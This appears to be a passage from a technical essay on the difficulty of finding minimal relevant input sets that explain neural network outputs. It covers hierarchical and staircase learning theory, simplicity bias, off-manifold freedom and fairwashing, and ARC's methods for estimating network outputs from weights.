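*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) turned this account into a theorem. Under mild conditions, an L-layer convolutional network trained one layer at a time by gradient descent learns the model from roughly m^L examples. With pairs of symbols (s = 2), five synonyms (m = 5) and six levels (L = 6), the input has 64 symbols and m^L is 15,625. A shallow network is conjectured to need m^(s^L) examples, or about 5 × 10^44.

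If a network copied such a hierarchy exactly, even minimum-size sufficient reasons would be easy to find. The hierarchy is a tree, in which each symbol belongs to only one patch, so we can work upwards from the inputs. In the three-input circuit at (1, 1, 0), for example, guaranteeing that x₁ AND x₂ is true requires fixing two inputs, and guaranteeing that NOT x₃ is true requires fixing one. The OR gate needs only one of them to be true, so the minimum-size sufficient reason is x₃ alone.

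With a larger vocabulary, we keep a table for each node of the tree. For every set of symbols, the table holds the smallest number of inputs we must fix to confine the node to that set. Eight symbols have 256 subsets, so combining two nodes means checking about 65,000 pairs of subsets. The work per node doesn't depend on d. If the free inputs are independent, a table of rounded probabilities handles thresholds below 1 in a similar way, with a small gap γ. This method also takes polynomial time for a fixed vocabulary and patch size.

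This method does not work on the hard classifiers because their formulas use the same variable in several clauses. A formula that used every variable only once would be trivial to satisfy. The search is therefore easy because variables are not reused, but compositional sparsity allows reuse. Real images and texts probably involve reuse, since one word can affect how we read several others.

*How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds blanks to the model to make its data more like images. Each informative symbol shares a small block with s₀ blanks and can sit anywhere in the block, just as the lines of a drawing can shift slightly without changing what it shows. With pairs of symbols, one blank per symbol and three levels, only 8 of the 64 inputs are informative, and under conditioning those eight are always a sufficient reason. Convolutional networks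 needed about (s₀ + 1)² times as many examples as they did without blanks, regardless of the number of levels.

### Staircases

Staircase functions describe structure through Fourier terms. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, consider functions such as

a₁ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₂a₃

where each term adds one input to the term before. The first input correlates with the output on its own, so training can find it first and use it to find the second. The single term a₁a₂a₃ gives no such clue, because no one or two of its inputs tell us anything about the output. Abbe and colleagues proved that layer-by-layer training learns staircase functions in polynomial time.

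*The merged-staircase property* (2022) relaxes the condition to require only that the terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new input. For functions that depend on only a few of d inputs, this condition is necessary and nearly sufficient for a two-layer network to learn them in a number of training steps proportional to d.

If a network copied a function of ten inputs exactly, we could find its smallest relevant sets by trying all 1,024 subsets of those inputs. When a function has many inputs, the merged-staircase condition doesn't make these sets easy to find. The graph function from earlier, which outputs the share of lines whose two ends are both 1, has terms for single points and for pairs, so it satisfies the condition. That makes it easy to learn, but it is still hard to explain, because choosing the best inputs to fix is the clique problem.

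The greedy search in Anchors fails on the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1, and this function also lacks the staircase property. Greedy searches and gradient descent both need inputs to be informative one at a time, so training may tend to avoid functions on which greedy searches fail. But this also depends on the data. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites a proof that gradient descent can learn functions of this type when the inputs are not uniformly distributed.

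### The preference for simple functions

Training may also favour simple functions regardless of the data. The sparse interactions measured in language models are one possible sign of this preference. Whether it makes explanations easier depends on what "simple" means.

Early experiments measured how well a function compresses. A function of seven bits has 128 outputs, which we can write as a string and compress with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm. There are about 3 × 10^38 such functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported that networks with random weights compute highly compressible functions far more often than chance would suggest. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) drew 100 million sets of random weights for ten-layer networks and found that this bias weakened in what physicists call the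 chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. Most of the functions drawn in that regime were complex.

More recent work often uses sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes to an input string that alter a function's output. Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proved that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost always has at least one string where no single-bit change alters the output. In the paper's experiments, the bias toward low sensitivity persisted after training.

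A preference for simplicity can also make a network learn the wrong function. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) trained transformers on 3,200 random functions of a few bits, with noise added to the inputs. The function that best predicts the output from noisy inputs is usually less sensitive than the true one. The larger this difference, the worse the transformers tended to be at recovering the true function.

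Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain a similar effect by adding the length of a rule to the length of the corrections needed to reproduce the data from it. Suppose "water" predicts "boat" correctly 90% of the time. Corrections then take about 0.47 bits per photograph. A rule that recognises boats perfectly but takes 1,000 more bits to write down gives a shorter total only after about 2,100 photographs. With fewer, the shortcut compresses the data better, and the relevant pixels will be water. Marty and colleagues found that networks switched between features in the order this theory predicts on a partly synthetic benchmark.

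No single measure of simplicity fits every case. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) uses a frequency-based measure and finds that the role of simplicity differs between kinds of image task. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity is hard to extend beyond binary inputs and describes language models poorly, partly because the first and last tokens consistently have the most influence.

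The greater difficulty for relevant sets is that the hard classifiers are simple by these measures. In the ten-variable example, changing one copy alters its variable only if the other six copies are all 1, which has probability 1/64 in a random string. The 70 copies therefore add at most 70/64 to the average sensitivity, and the padding adds practically nothing. The total is at most about 1.1 for a classifier with 19,672 inputs, compared with 1 for a function that just copies one bit.

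Friedgut proved that a function with low average sensitivity is close to one that depends on few inputs. The hard classifier is close to such a function, since it agrees with the constant 0 on at least 92% of random strings, but the string to be explained is one of the exceptions. The classifier also has a short description, since a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses of three variables each fits into about 17 kilobytes.

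Conversely, a bias towards low sensitivity can exclude functions that are trivial to explain. For the function that copies the first bit, that bit alone is a sufficient reason for every output. The function's sensitivity is 1 at every string, never 0, so *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn it on long inputs.

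### Agreement on the data is not enough

All these accounts describe a network's behaviour on data like its training data, but the random completions in a test of relevance are usually unlike anything in training. In a random hierarchy with ten symbols, where each symbol can be replaced by any of five pairs, 50 of the 100 possible pairs are valid. A random string of 64 symbols contains 32 pairs, and the probability that all of them are valid is about one in four billion. The hierarchy assigns no class to a string with an invalid pair, so a theorem about learning the hierarchy cannot determine the network's output on that string.

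Two inputs are enough to show how much this matters. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, and a classifier outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is more than 1. Each example pushes both weights by the same amount, so training changes their sum and never their difference. If training raises the sum from 0 to 2, the result depends on where the weights started:

| Weights at the start | Weights after training | Smallest sufficient reason at (1, 1) |
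|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | x₁ and x₂ |
| 1 and −1 | 2 and 0 | x₁ |
| −1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | x₂ |

All three classifiers are correct on every example, but they have different relevant sets because they started from different random weights.

Melamed and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in two-layer ReLU networks when the data lie on a flat surface and training adjusts only the first layer. The part of each neuron's weights perpendicular to the surface keeps its random initial value. If k of the m neurons are active and ℓ of the d directions contain no data, the output's steepest rate of change in those ℓ directions is at least √(kℓ/2md). If MNIST lay exactly on its 153-dimensional surface and half the neurons were active, this bound would be about 0.45.

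Smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the effect. In the two-input example, a weight penalty would shrink the difference to zero and always lead to the first row. The explanation would then be reproducible but would reflect the penalty rather than the data, which favour none of the three rows.

People can also exploit this freedom on purpose. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proved that for any classifier there is another that agrees with it on all data but whose explanations can be controlled almost completely. A bank could use this to make a decision based on gender appear to be based on financial records. The theorem concerns popular scoring methods, many of which respond mainly to directions that contain no data.

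A similar construction makes relevant sets hard to find. Suppose every image in a dataset has a black border of 300 pixels. We take an ordinary two-class classifier and change what it does when any border pixel is white. In that case, it evaluates the ten-variable formula on 70 pixels in the middle of the image and returns the original class only if the formula is true. The new classifier matches the original on every real image.

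Random completions almost always contain a white border pixel, so the border serves the same purpose as the padding. As before, a relevant set of at most 70 pixels exists if the formula is satisfiable, and otherwise every relevant set includes the whole border. Larger images have room for larger formulas, so even perfect accuracy on all possible data cannot make small relevant sets easy to find. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a network, but proving that would require using some property of the training method.

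### Ways around the problem

One response is to include partly masked inputs in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) tested this on text by adding a copy of each example in a batch that kept the label but only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets, but the models became much more robust to missing tokens.

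This kind of training teaches a network to predict the class from the visible inputs. Relevance then depends less on the random initial weights and more on how well those inputs predict the class. For very simple data, this would almost give the missing theorem. In the earlier example of a disease and its symptoms, suppose a network learns the correct probability of the disease for every possible mask. The same ranking of symptoms then finds the smallest set that brings the network's output probability to 90%.

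The unproved step is the assumption about training, because 784 inputs have 2^784 possible masks and training covers only a tiny share of them. The data also have to be simple, because if the examples were random strings labelled by one of the hard classifiers, a network that handled every mask perfectly would be as hard to explain as that classifier.

Another response is to rely on the architecture, which constrains a network on every input, even those unlike the data. Danhofer and colleagues point out that convolutional networks compute compositionally sparse functions because each filter sees only a small patch. Compositional sparsity alone is too weak a restriction, as the hard circuits show. Ren, Dandi and colleagues trained a more restricted network, whose patches do not overlap, so each input feeds only one branch of a tree. If each patch could also pass on only one of, say, eight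 values, the table method would find minimum-size sufficient reasons for any weights. The method does not apply to ordinary convolutional networks, because their patches overlap and pass on many numbers.

The last option is to test relevance only on realistic completions. This conditioning removes the objection, because two networks that agree on all data then have the same relevant sets. It has the drawback that Wäldchen and colleagues illustrated with boats and water, and it doesn't reduce the exponential number of sets to choose from.

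### Estimating outputs from the weights

Other researchers study whether trained networks have explanations that an algorithm could find and use, even if no human could read them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory, wants to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running the network on samples. ARC mainly wants to do this to estimate the probability of rare, catastrophic behaviour.

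Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for networks with random weights. Like the rate-distortion heuristic, their method passes means and variances from layer to layer, but it also tracks higher cumulants, which measure how a distribution departs from a bell curve and how several neurons vary together:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. For independent, normally distributed inputs, all of them are zero except the variances.
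2. At each layer, use the weights to compute the cumulants of the neurons' totals.
3. Approximate the activation function by a polynomial and compute the cumulants of its outputs.
4. After the last layer, return the estimated mean.

For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their method needs only n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. At a width of 256 and with equal computation, sampling's squared error was about 1,000 times that of the best versions with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

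The method was especially good at small probabilities. It estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always have produced no such event.

These guarantees hold for random weights. Wu and colleagues expect that handling trained networks will require separating the structure added by training from the remaining randomness. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Competing with sampling* states the general hope that every training algorithm has a matching explaining algorithm, which observes the training, takes about as long, and produces an explanation. An estimator given that explanation should match the accuracy of sampling in the same time, without extrapolating from examples. ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress for two-layer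 networks in which training adjusts only the second layer.

Recovering a network's structure may require observing its training. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no analysis of the finished network could recover its structure. The same post acknowledges that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure has to be identified and used.

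A related conjecture is only about whether explanations exist. Roughly, if a network has a property that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random network, the conjecture is that the property has a short explanation that a fast algorithm can check. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose a family of random networks suitable for stating the conjecture. These networks give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, which requires an activation function that averages zero. ReLUs are never negative, so they must be shifted down. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

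This research could help with counting for relevant sets. In ARC's principle, part of the input is a fixed context and the rest is random. Estimating the average output for a given context is the same as checking a relevant set. But under the principle, the estimates are accurate only on average over random contexts, and for one division of the input at a time.

Sampling already makes counting easy when a gap of 0.1 is acceptable. Estimates from the network's weights would matter more for thresholds very close to 1, because sampling then takes many runs. For example, it takes about three million runs to confirm that an output changes less than once in a million completions. Estimates from weights also vary smoothly with the weights and the input distribution, so they could give heuristics such as rate-distortion explanation a better objective.

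They would not remove the need to search, because the approximation theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues holds even when checking a set is easy. To help with the search, an explaining algorithm would have to record something else during training, such as which inputs the network had learned to combine, in a form that rules out most sets without testing them. ARC's principle does not require such a record.
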